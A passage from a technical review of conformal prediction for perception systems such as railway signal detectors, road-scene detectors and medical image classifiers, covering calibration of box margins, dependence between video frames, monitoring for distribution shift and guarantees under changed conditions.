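The stretch also depends on the choice of loss. DiffusionDet needed a stretch of 3.22 to enclose whole signals, but only 1.56 when the loss counted missed area. An older criterion required 90% of images to have at least three quarters of their signals fully enclosed. This raised the stretch to 9.83, which Andéol and colleagues consider unusable.

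Even these figures probably understate the problem of missed signals. The researchers selected images from the videos by running a detector with a low confidence threshold, then labelled every visible signal in those images by hand. Signals that no detector responds to are therefore likely to be under-represented. Images without a signal also count as zero loss, so if a fifth of the images show none, an average loss of 10% overall allows an average of 12.5% in the rest. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach a low enough level of risk.

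### Setting the detection threshold before the margin

The railway studies kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3. A missed signal may have had a box with a confidence of 0.2, which this threshold discarded. Lowering the threshold recovers such boxes but also lets in more false alarms. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate the threshold as well as the margin:

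1. Lower the confidence threshold until the detection loss, corrected as in conformal risk control, is at most a chosen level, such as 2%.
2. Using the boxes that remain, find the smallest margin that keeps the corrected localisation loss at or below another level, such as 5%. Label sets can be calibrated in the same way, with their own 5%.

Both steps use the same calibration images, which causes a problem. The threshold from step 1 already fits those images, so a new image is no longer interchangeable with them in step 2. A second calibration set would solve this, but labelled images are expensive.

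The method instead computes two thresholds. The stricter one assumes that the new image will have no detection loss, and the more lenient one assumes the worst possible loss. A threshold chosen from all n+1 images, using the new image's true loss, would lie between them. The engineers calibrate the margin with the stricter threshold, which leaves fewer boxes and so requires a wider margin. In service they use the lenient threshold, which keeps more boxes. The finished system therefore keeps at least as many boxes as a reference system chosen from all n+1 images, and its margins are at least as wide. By symmetry, the reference system's expected localisation loss is at most 5%, so the finished system's is too.

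The proof requires that keeping more boxes never increases the loss, but pairing boxes with objects can violate this condition. An extra box may become the closest match for an object but contain less of it than the previous match did. The largest-loss remedy described earlier restores the guarantee but can widen the margins.

Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 types of object, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With DETR, the detection loss was just under its 2% limit and the localisation loss was close to 5%. This required 19 to 26 boxes per image, depending on the detection loss. The stretch was 1.06 when the localisation loss counted missed area, and 1.58 when it counted objects not fully enclosed. These are the best results from many combinations of settings. A notable share of the others gave boxes as large as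 the image or sets with dozens of labels.

The detection loss in these tests is weaker than its name suggests, because it only compares the number of boxes with the number of objects. Five boxes around one car would satisfy it in an image of that car and four pedestrians. In their road-scene tests, Taylor and colleagues used a stricter loss, the share of objects without a matching box of the right type. This is closer to what a hazard analysis needs, but neither loss limits false alarms.

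The pairing rule greatly affected the size of the sets. The table shows the best results for DETR when the combined limit for localisation and labels was 10%.

| Predicted box paired with each object | Stretch | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|
| Best overlap, by a variant of IoU | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Least enlargement needed | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest probability for the true label | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of enlargement and label | 1.40 | 8.7 |

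If the rule pairs each object with the predicted box that needs the least enlargement, a pedestrian may be paired with a large box drawn around a bus. The margin can then stay small, but the label set has to include "pedestrian" for a box that the detector classifies as a bus. Pairing by label may instead require a large margin, because the best match may be a pedestrian on the other side of the image. Several objects may also share one predicted box, so a low localisation loss doesn't prove that the detector found each object separately.

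Taylor and colleagues repeated the COCO experiment with the official code and another detector, YOLOv8x. The overall risk stayed within its limit in every configuration, but the boxes needed less enlargement than in the published results. They concluded that the difference most likely came from how the software rescaled boxes when it processed images in batches. Calibration compensates for such an error by widening the margins, so the risk can stay within its limit even when the software has a fault.

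### Road scenes with several types of object

A car's detector may recognise that something is in the road but give it the wrong label, which matters if each type of object has its own margin. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) therefore calibrate a label set first, with 99% coverage for each type, and then use the largest margin for any label in the set. If the box step has 90% coverage, they multiply the two figures to get 89.1%. This assumes that the two kinds of miss are independent, which they may not be. Adding the miss rates gives a lower bound of 89% coverage without that assumption.

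Their largest test used BDD100K, a collection of 70,000 road images, with 70% of them for calibration. The detector was a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. Each edge of the predicted box got an interval on both sides, which gives an inner and an outer limit for the true box. The table shows results for the box step alone, with a target of 90% and the Bonferroni correction.

| Method | Average interval width | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
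|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 51 pixels | 91% | 99.9% | 97% | 77% |
| Quantile regression | 52 pixels | 91% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| Scaled by disagreement among five detectors | 64 pixels | 91% | 87% | 90% | 93% |

Overall coverage was almost identical, but fixed intervals failed to cover nearly a quarter of the large objects, which are often the closest to the car. Scaling the intervals by the disagreement among five detectors largely corrected this, though it made them wider on average and would require the car to run all five detectors. Only coverage for each object type is guaranteed, so the improvement across sizes is an experimental result. Timans and colleagues also count only detected objects when measuring coverage.

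Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, trained a single network to predict both the position of each box edge and its uncertainty, then used the uncertainty to scale the intervals. Across three sets of driving images, this reduced a combined penalty for wide intervals and misses by up to 39% compared with fixed-width intervals, without loss of coverage.

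### Letting the system decline to answer

A classifier can also refuse to answer when it is too uncertain. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) add a second threshold for this purpose. The first threshold determines the label set in the usual way. They choose the second on the calibration data to catch as many unreliable predictions as possible while rejecting few reliable ones.

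They tested this on two collections of photographs and a collection of three-dimensional shapes that stood in for laser-scanner data, all with artificial rain, fog, snow and blur. The tests involved classifying single objects, not finding them in road scenes. As conditions worsened, the share of refusals rose from 13.5% to 63.4%. The paper's summary reports coverage above 90%, but its detailed results show coverage falling to 77% for one photograph collection under the heaviest blur and to 70% for the shapes in the heaviest fog.

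The conformal guarantee covers all inputs, including those the system declines to answer, so the miss rate among answered inputs can be higher than the guarantee suggests. If 10% of all label sets omit the true label and the system declines 63.4% of inputs, every miss could fall among the remaining 36.6%, where the miss rate would be 27%. A sensible rule should do much better because it declines the hardest cases, but the coverage theorem does not guarantee this. A guarantee for the answered cases requires calibrating for them directly, as Angelopoulos did for the classifier that answers only above a confidence threshold. In a detector, such a rule can reject doubtful boxes, but it cannot flag a signal for which the detector produced no box.

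## What exchangeability requires of perception in service

Most of the tests described so far got exchangeability by randomly splitting one image collection. The frames a train's camera records next winter will not have been randomly mixed with the ones its engineers labelled last summer, so exchangeability in service is an empirical claim that the developers have to defend.

The claim of exchangeability fails if an expert could tell a service frame from the calibration frames more often than by chance. The expert may use any clue, such as the landscape, the light, the lens, the type of signal or the speed of the train.

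### What has to stay the same

Coverage depends on the proportions of each kind of image as well as on which kinds appear. The detector in the earlier example has 97% coverage by day and 27% at night. If the share of night frames rises from 10% to 30%, its overall coverage falls from 90% to 76%, although every frame is of a familiar kind. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports this effect for an image classifier. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target in some of the 100 test environments, each of which had a different mixture of 26 kinds of image.

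Software is part of the sensor too. Taylor and colleagues found a batching fault in published detection code. On a small set of photographs, the boxes needed a stretch of 1.24 when the code handled one image at a time and 4.70 when it handled eight. A developer who calibrated on single images and then deployed the batched version would have margins far too small, even with the same network and camera. Updating the network has a similar effect, as *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) points out, so a new version needs a new calibration.

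Developers also rarely label frames at random. Labelling is expensive, so they pick frames that look useful, such as those showing near misses or odd weather, or those in which the detector found something. A calibration set full of hard cases makes the prediction sets larger than necessary, while one that favours images where the detector responded makes them too small. The railway studies may have the second problem because a detector helped select their images. The safest source of calibration data is a random sample of journeys, kept apart from the frames developers collect for training.

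The system's own actions can also break exchangeability. Engineers usually record calibration data while a human drives. Once the system can brake, it may slow down whenever its prediction set includes "red", and so spend longer in front of signals it has trouble classifying. Frames of those signals then make up a larger share of its input than of the calibration data. Running the system in the background while a human drives does not reveal this, because the human still determines which frames come next.

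### Errors in the labels

The theorem treats the calibration label as the truth. Suppose annotators get a random 2% of the labels so badly wrong that those examples always have very large scores. With a 90% target, the threshold rises a little and true coverage is about 92%, which does no harm. With a 99% target, the threshold must be high enough to include half of the mislabelled examples. The size of the annotators' mistakes then determines the size of every prediction set. Strict targets therefore need labels with an error rate well below α.

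Systematic labelling errors can instead make the threshold too low. To save time, annotators often correct the detector's own boxes rather than draw new ones. If they leave small errors uncorrected, the calibration scores will be too low and the margins too small. A test that used labels made the same way would not reveal the problem.

Experts sometimes disagree about what is there. Taylor and colleagues describe work by Hulsman and colleagues, who used conformal risk control to limit missed nodules in lung scans to 10%. When they counted only nodules that at least three readers had marked, the detector found 91% of them with 2.25 false alarms per scan. On the set with the least agreement between readers, false alarms rose to 118 per scan. Experts can also disagree about whether a signal is there when it is half hidden by leaves or barely visible in fog, so a safety case should state the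 rule used to decide.

### Why 10,000 frames may count as 20

A camera that takes 25 images a second records 500 images of a signal that stays in view for 20 seconds. If low sun makes the detector draw its box too low in one image, the box will probably be too low in the next. All the images from a drive also share the weather, the camera and the dirt on the lens.

Suppose engineers film 20 drives and label 500 frames from each, and take the extreme case in which the error stays the same throughout a drive. The 10,000 frames then contain only 20 different scores. For a 90% target, the usual formula picks the 9,001st smallest frame score, which is the 19th smallest drive score. Coverage on future drives therefore has the distribution Beta(19, 2), with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points and an 18% chance of being below 85%. If they treated the frames as independent, the engineers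 would instead calculate Beta(9001, 1000), which has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

Average coverage in this example is 19/21, which meets the target only by luck. With 15 drives of 500 frames, the formula selects the score of the 14th drive, and average coverage is 14/16, or 87.5%, which is below the target. Pooling the frames can therefore invalidate even the marginal guarantee.

Real frames are less alike than this. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent examples that would estimate an average, such as a miss rate, equally well:

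effective number = N / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

Here N is the number of frames, m is the number per drive, and ρ is the correlation between two frames from the same drive. For the 20 drives, a correlation of 0.5 gives 40 effective examples, 0.1 gives 196, and 0.01 gives 1,669. Engineers can estimate ρ from the hits and misses in their own data, and an assessor should ask for this estimate whenever a safety case includes a frame count.

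Spacing the frames out helps only partly. Andéol and colleagues left at least five seconds between their railway images, but the images all came from 41 videos. Medical data are grouped in a similar way. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) used 7,788 prostate biopsies from 1,192 men, an average of about 6.5 per man.

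A random split of frames hides the problem because neighbouring frames end up in both the calibration and test sets. The test then shows only that the threshold works on more frames from the same drives. Taylor and colleagues keep near-duplicate frames together when they divide their data, which removes the worst of this overlap.

### Calibrating on whole drives

The simplest remedy is to pick one frame at random from each drive. If the drives are exchangeable, these frames are too, and the ordinary theorem applies with n equal to the number of drives. However, this discards most of the labels.

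*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) keeps all the frames but weights them by drive. Each of K calibration drives gets a total weight of 1/(K+1), split equally among its frames. The remaining 1/(K+1) goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new drive. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1−α. With 20 drives and a 90% target, the threshold must cover at least 94.5% of the calibration frames, counting each drive equally.

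Coverage on a frame from a new drive is then at least 1−α and, without ties, at most 1−α+2/(K+1). For α = 0.1, the upper limit is 99.5% with 20 drives and 92% with 99, so with few drives the prediction sets may be much larger than necessary. The theorem requires the drives to be exchangeable and the frames to be exchangeable within each drive. Frames in time order are not exchangeable. Shuffling them within each drive makes them so, and the guarantee then applies to a frame picked at random from the new drive.

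That is still an average, so nine drives in ten could have perfect coverage while the tenth has none. Scoring each drive as a whole avoids this. *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* (Brodeur, Charest and Archambault, 2026) does the same with patients, using a network that predicts the radiation dose at each of about two million points, or voxels, in a cancer patient's head and neck. Patients are plausibly exchangeable, but neighbouring voxels in one patient are not separate draws, so Brodeur and colleagues gave each patient a single score and calibrated on 50 patients.

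They tried two scores. With a patient's largest error as the score, the intervals should contain the true dose at every voxel for at least 90% of patients. With the 90th percentile of the patient's errors, the intervals should contain the true dose at 90% or more of the voxels, again for at least 90% of patients. Over 25 random divisions of the data, the two scores met these conditions in 91% and 90% of test patients. On a scale that ends at 80 gray, the intervals were typically 44 to 56 gray wide with the largest error and about 18 gray wide with the percentile. The largest error depends on a single voxel per patient, and this made the stricter guarantee almost useless even though the network's average error was only 2.5 gray.

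Part of the width comes from the labels. Doctors can often choose between several acceptable plans, for example one that spares the left salivary gland and one that spares the right, but the data contain only one plan per patient. An interval that must cover both choices at each voxel will be wide, however good the network is.

For a railway, the percentile score would support a claim such as "in at least 90% of drives, the boxes contain the whole signal in at least 90% of frames". This is closer to what a hazard analysis needs than an average over frames. The claim requires at least 9 drives, or 29 to make it with 95% confidence, so the 20 drives in the example are too few for 95% confidence.

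Even a drive may be too small to treat as an independent unit. Drives on the same day share the weather, and if one camera filmed all of them, the calibration set contains only one camera. A fleet of 200 trains will have 200 cameras, each mounted slightly differently. The unit should be the largest thing that varies between calibration and service, and collecting 29 independent examples of it may be the most expensive part of the exercise.

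Soon after a system moves to a new line, engineers may have a few labelled frames from it, but too few for a separate calibration. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines these with data from older groups. The method gives the new group the size of a randomly chosen old one and removes that old group from the calibration data. It uses half of the early observations to adjust the model's predictions to the new group and adds the scores of the rest to the calibration scores. It assigns infinite scores to the observations still to come. Coverage is again at least 1−α, but the proof assumes that the number of observations in a group is unrelated to how difficult the group is. Trains that slow down in fog would violate this assumption because they record more frames there.

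*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the ordinary method and calculates how much dependence in the data can reduce coverage. Its lower bound on coverage is 1−α minus three penalties. The first is a limit on how far the share of calibration scores below a threshold strays from its true value, the second is the probability that it strays further, and the third measures how strongly the new case depends on the training data. All three become small if the dependence between observations fades quickly enough over time, compared with the length of the recording.

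In their simulations, each number in a series was λ times the previous one plus fresh noise. With a 90% target, coverage stayed above 89% for values of λ up to 0.99 and dropped markedly only at 0.999 and above. This result may not carry over to video, because the models in the simulation were given the previous 11 numbers, so their errors came mainly from the fresh noise, which is independent from one step to the next. A detector's errors persist from frame to frame, and conformal prediction is sensitive to dependence between scores. The main theorems also assume that the distribution stays the same, and an extension subtracts a further penalty if it drifts.

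### Coverage on data from elsewhere

Pathology offers some of the clearest tests because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to recognise tumour tissue in slides from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 small image patches. Coverage met the target on further patches from the same clinics but fell below it on patches from two other clinics. Coverage also fell when only the proportions of the two labels changed.

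Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the new clinics restored the coverage. But the collection has only 50 annotated slides, so the patches used for recalibration and testing probably came from many of the same slides. The experiment shows that local recalibration works for slides already collected, but whether it works for a new slide depends on how many slides the 1,000 patches came from.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, report a more favourable result for TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer. They trained one network on a collection of 941 slides and also tested it on a separate collection of 1,306. Coverage reached its target on both collections at three error levels. For larger pretrained models, they treated each collection as a hospital with its own training and validation data. The theorem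 predicts good coverage in that arrangement, so an assessor of such a study should first find out whose slides were used to set the threshold.

Ries and colleagues ran a similar test on road scenes. They took a detector trained on ordinary driving images and recalibrated it on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. The boxes had a guaranteed coverage of 60% and reached 72%, almost the same as the 74% on the original type of image. Recalibrating on local data therefore restored the guarantee, but it did not improve the detector itself, and it corrected fewer of the badly placed boxes than calibration had on ordinary images.

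Without recalibration, results on driving data vary widely. When Taylor and colleagues tried the clear-day threshold at night, it missed far more objects than its limit allowed. Two studies used nuScenes, a collection of recordings from cars, to predict where other road users would go. One of them, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), calibrated its margin on 1,000 road users driving straight. On road users who were turning, average coverage was 66.9% against a target of 90%, and it did not reach 90% in any of 1,000 repetitions. The calibrated margin was about 20 metres, and about 31 metres would have been enough.

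In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), calibration on road users slower than 5 metres per second gave 99.8% coverage on faster ones, again with a target of 90%. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but the result shows only that this particular change made the sets too large instead of too small. An engineer who knows that conditions have changed still does not know whether coverage will rise or fall.

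The choice of score also affects how well coverage holds on images that differ from the calibration data. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) compares several scores on such images. The adaptive score largely kept its coverage by producing larger sets. A variant that penalises large sets lost coverage, as did the simple softmax score. A designer who tunes a score to give the smallest sets on familiar images may therefore lose coverage on unfamiliar ones.

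All these figures come from recorded data. Very few coverage figures, if any, have been published for conformal predictors in regular service on cars, trains or aircraft. There is little research on difficult driving conditions, even using recorded data. Taylor and colleagues found one earlier conformal method designed for such conditions, and its published coverage combines all conditions.

### Objects that calibration never included

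A classifier whose only labels are red, yellow and green cannot put "out of service" in its prediction set. If 5% of the signals in service belong to a type that was absent from training and calibration, the prediction set will miss the correct label for all of them. If coverage on the other signals is 90%, overall coverage is 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. Lowering α does not prevent the misses on the new type, because even a set that contains every known label would omit the correct one.

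Zhang and colleagues tested this with 631 slides of cancers from other organs. The networks without safeguards often classified these slides as one of the two lung cancers. TRUECAM adds a check that measures how far an image lies from the training data and rejects distant images before classification. On an equal mix of lung and other slides, TRUECAM had the same error rate as on lung slides alone.

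Such a check depends on new objects looking different from known ones. Ngnie proves in *CP-POL + PPI* that no test based on the input alone can reliably detect unseen labels without an assumption about how they differ from known ones. Tissue from another organ probably looks different. A temporary railway signal that resembles a permanent one but has another meaning would not, and the railway can deal with it better by controlling which signals it installs than by relying on the camera to detect it.

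An object detector may produce no box for a new type of object. Even a loss that counts missed objects includes such misses only if annotators labelled objects of that type in the calibration images.

### Testing exchangeability during operation

Since exchangeability can fail at any time, engineers would like an alarm. The standard tool is the conformal test martingale, which works like a gambler who bets against exchangeability. After each new labelled case, the method does the following:

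1. Compute the case's nonconformity score.
2. Compute its p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large. Ties count by a random fraction.
3. Multiply the gambler's capital, which starts at 1, by a betting function of the p-value.

If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The betting function must average 1 over that range, which makes the game fair. One choice, 0.5/√p, multiplies the capital by 5 when p is 0.01, leaves it unchanged when p is 0.25, and halves it when p is 1. Unusually large errors give small p-values, so a run of them makes the capital grow quickly.

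The alarm sounds when the capital reaches 1/α, where α is now the tolerated probability of a false alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses α = 0.001, so the gambler must turn 1 into 1,000. In a fair game, the expected capital stays at 1. If the chance of ever reaching 1,000 were more than one in 1,000, a gambler who stopped there would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most α, however long the system runs. An ordinary statistical test repeated every day does not have this guarantee.

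Detection can be slow, however. With this betting function, the gambler typically loses about 18% of the capital on each ordinary case. Suppose that errors change so that every new one is larger than all the earlier ones. By a rough calculation, the alarm takes 27 such cases if the change comes after 100 ordinary cases, and about 1,500 if it comes after 10,000. Versions that keep restarting the bet avoid most of the loss from a long run of ordinary cases.

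The other cause of delay is that each bad case joins the scores used for comparison, so later bad cases look less unusual. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination. Comparing every new score with one fixed reference set avoids this, but the p-values are then no longer independent and the usual proof fails. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed set and checks the false-alarm rate only by experiment.

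*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) restores the proof by working out how each rank depends on the earlier ones. The n reference scores create n+1 gaps where a new score can fall. If m new scores have arrived and c of them fell into a particular gap, the next one falls there with probability (c+1)/(n+m+1). These probabilities set the gambler's odds, so the false-alarm bound holds exactly.

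All of these tests assume that the monitored scores would be exchangeable if nothing had changed. Scores from consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, so one badly boxed signal could produce 500 small p-values and an alarm on an ordinary day. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasting, where a monitor's scores are dependent because the forecast errors are. A railway would have to bet once per drive, so the 27 bad cases in the example would be 27 bad drives.

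Monitoring also needs labels, because the score compares the model's output with the true answer. *Exchangeability Testing*, a guide to the Python library MAPIE, notes that labels can arrive late and in batches, as long as they are representative and the cases stay in their original order. For trains, a map of signal positions and a record of the train's location could supply the true distance to many signals after each journey, but cars have no such map of pedestrians.

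A monitor can work without labels by tracking a property of the input, such as the classifier's confidence. According to *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), a score based on inputs alone detects changed images, but detecting a changed relation between images and answers requires a score that uses labels. For example, if a workshop fits a lens with a slightly longer focal length, every signal looks a little closer than it is. The images still look ordinary, so an input monitor is likely to miss the change.

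An alarm does not necessarily mean danger. The faster road users in the nuScenes test would probably have triggered one, although their coverage was 99.8%. MAPIE also offers a narrower test that raises an alarm only when the error rate rises above a reference level.

The absence of an alarm is even harder to interpret. The false-alarm bound limits how often the monitor raises an alarm without cause, but not how often it misses a real change. A monitor that bets on large errors gains no evidence from a change that affects one frame in 1,000, or from one that makes some errors larger and others smaller. MAPIE warns users not to treat the absence of an alarm as confirmation that exchangeability holds. Even a perfect test could assess only the data it had received, so 1,000 summer drives without an alarm would not show that exchangeability holds in snow.

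## Guarantees that allow for a change of conditions

An alarm shows that service data have changed, but it does not restore coverage. Engineers can recalibrate once they have labeled enough new data. Until then, they need a guarantee that holds under some kind of change, and every such guarantee replaces exchangeability with another assumption.

In the earlier day and night example, coverage falls from 90% to 76% when the share of night frames rises from 10% in calibration to 30% in service. How well a method can restore coverage depends on what the engineers know about the change.

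### Reweighting for a known change in the inputs

Under covariate shift, some kinds of input become more or less common, but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each calibration score a weight:

w(x) = (probability of x in service) / (probability of x in calibration)

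In the example, a day frame has weight 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and a night frame has weight 0.3/0.1 = 3. The new input x also gets its weight, attached to an infinite score because its true score is unknown. The threshold q(x) is the smallest t for which

(total weight of calibration scores up to t) ≥ (1−α) × (total weight of all calibration scores + w(x))

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary split conformal threshold.

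If someone shuffles the n+1 examples, each has a probability of 1/(n+1) of being the one from service under exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to the example's weight, so a night frame is almost four times as likely as a day frame to be the new one. The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, and it lies at or below their weighted 90th percentile at least 90% of the time. Replacing the new score with infinity can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds.

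This can widen the interval or leave it unlimited, as the 19 distance measurements show. Suppose the engineers made 17 of them by day and two at night, with night errors of 7.4 and 14.0 metres. For a new signal by day, the total weight is 20, so the threshold must cover a weight of 18. The errors up to 9.0 metres cover only 16.2, so the threshold rises from 9.0 to 14.0 metres. For a new signal at night, there are only two night measurements, and the infinite score alone holds 13.5% of the weight, so the interval is unlimited.

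A common formula for the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative is

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 900 day frames and 100 night frames, this gives an effective number of 692 if 30% of service is at night. If all service is at night, the effective number is 100, because the day frames then have zero weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They used a quarter of the data for calibration and created a shift by resampling the test data to make some inputs more common. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%. The weighted method's coverage varied more between splits than ordinary coverage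 had without the shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective number of calibration points.

In that test they knew the weights exactly because they had created the shift themselves. In practice, engineers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled service inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from service, the weight is p/(1−p), up to a constant factor that cancels. Estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage on the wing data, but those data have only five input variables, and the artificial shift had the form that one of the two classifiers assumed. The other, more flexible classifier sometimes gave a p of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap it.

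This problem would be much worse with images. A good classifier can probably tell summer frames from winter frames every time, which leaves the summer frames with weights near zero. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a solution for when a simple factor, such as the hour of the day, causes the change. If frames taken at a given hour look the same in calibration and service, the weight depends only on how common that hour is, which a railway can calculate from its timetable.

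For a few named conditions, such as day and night, calibrating separately for each is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee. The weighted threshold guarantees 90% coverage only for day and night together, so coverage might be 99% by day and 69% at night. Weighting is more useful for a cause that varies continuously, such as the height of the sun.

Weighting cannot correct for a condition that never occurred in calibration, because the ratio of probabilities is then infinite. It also cannot correct for a different lens, which changes the relation between image and distance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that weighting also assumes a service distribution that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the calibration data. A train that brakes according to its prediction sets violates this assumption, since those sets depend on the calibration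 data. Researchers have derived weights for one step of such feedback, but using them requires knowing how the sets change the inputs.

### When the mix of answers changes

Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs with each label look the same as before. Suppose 20% of the calibration signals were red, and 40% are red on a new line near a busy station. Red signals then have weight 2 and the others 0.75. The label of a new signal is unknown, so the method tests each candidate label with that label's weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) in their textbook.

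Engineers can estimate the new proportions without labelling anything. Suppose the classifier outputs "red" for 90% of red signals, 5% of other signals, and 39% of the images from the new line. If r is the true share of red signals on that line, then 0.9r + 0.05(1−r) = 0.39, so r is 40%.

Such estimates contain sampling error. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) accounts for it by computing a region that contains the true weights with probability at least 1−δ, then enlarging the prediction set to cover all the weights in that region. The prediction set can miss the truth only if the region excludes the true weights or the conformal step fails, so the probability of a miss is at most α + δ. More unlabelled data should shrink the region, which makes the prediction set smaller.

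A classifier for three railway signal colours hardly needs weighting, because each colour can have its own threshold, as each label does in Vovk's test on the spam filter. Coverage then holds within each colour and therefore for any mix of colours. Weighting is more attractive when there are many labels and some have too few examples for separate calibration.

### Small changes of unknown form

Engineers often suspect that conditions have changed slightly but can't say how. The usual measure of such a change is the total-variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a frame is equally likely to come from calibration or service, the best possible guess at its origin after seeing it is right with probability (1+d)/2. When the share of night frames rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes, d is 0.2.

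A miss is an event, so its probability can rise by at most d. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) uses this to prove that coverage in service is at least 1 − α − d. The argument also applies to a finished predictor. If its threshold gives 90% coverage with 95% confidence under the calibration conditions, coverage in service is at least 90% − d with the same confidence. In the day and night example, the guaranteed coverage is 70% and the actual coverage is 76%.

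This bound treats all the calibration data as equally out of date. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the engineer give each calibration example i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, for example with more weight on recent data. The new example gets weight 1, and the threshold is a weighted percentile as before. They prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

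Here dᵢ measures how much swapping calibration example i with the new example changes the joint distribution of all the scores. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total-variation distance between the distributions of those two examples.

The proof swaps the new example with one of the n+1 examples, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to the weights. The drawn example's score exceeds the weighted threshold with probability at most α. Swapping example i with the new one changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ, and averaging over the draw gives the formula.

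Unlike the weights for covariate shift, these weights do not have to match the change. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the method keeps its full coverage, whereas incorrect covariate-shift weights can reduce coverage even when nothing has changed.

Suppose an example that is j steps old gets weight r^j. If the distribution drifts by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1−r). With r = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is two percentage points. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most r^k. With the same r, that is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

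Giving old data less weight limits how strict the coverage target can be. With r = 0.99, the new example always holds at least 1% of the total weight, however long the record, so a target of 99% or more produces infinitely wide intervals. A 99.9% target needs r above 0.999, and the same slow drift could then lower coverage by up to 20 percentage points.

Barber and colleagues tried the method on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, which had 3,444 time points over two and a half years. The target coverage was 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%, and weighting the scores raised this to 89.0% with intervals 7% wider. When the prediction model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones. In a simulation with two abrupt changes, the three versions covered 83.5%, 88.4% and 90.6%, and the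 version with the weighted model again had the narrowest intervals. Much of the benefit came from updating the model, which is not possible when the certificate applies to a frozen network.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from misses to other losses.

This bound is hard to use in a safety case because nobody knows the distances. If an expert can always tell winter frames from summer frames, the distance between the images is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The formula needs only the distance between scores, which can be small even when the images look entirely different, because the detector may perform equally well on both. But measuring that distance requires scores from service, which require true labels, and an engineer with enough of those can simply recalibrate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tries to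 estimate and reduce the loss of coverage with unlabelled data. Without labels, though, it would need further assumptions to handle a change like the new lens.

Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights. That seems right if the aim is better coverage, but an assessor who has to accept a specific coverage figure also needs a limit on the drift.

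### Guarding against every change up to a stated size

Engineers can enlarge the sets in advance instead of calculating how much a change might reduce coverage. In the simplest case, they have labelled data for each condition on a list but don't know which condition the next frame will come from. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) computes a p-value for each candidate answer under every condition and keeps the answer if the largest p-value exceeds α. Coverage then holds for each condition and for any mixture of them.

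If all conditions share one score, this amounts to using the largest of their thresholds, so every daytime frame gets the margin that nighttime frames need. The paper reduces this extra margin by learning scores suited to the combined method. In its experiments, the resulting sets could be about as small as those calibrated for one condition with a standard score.

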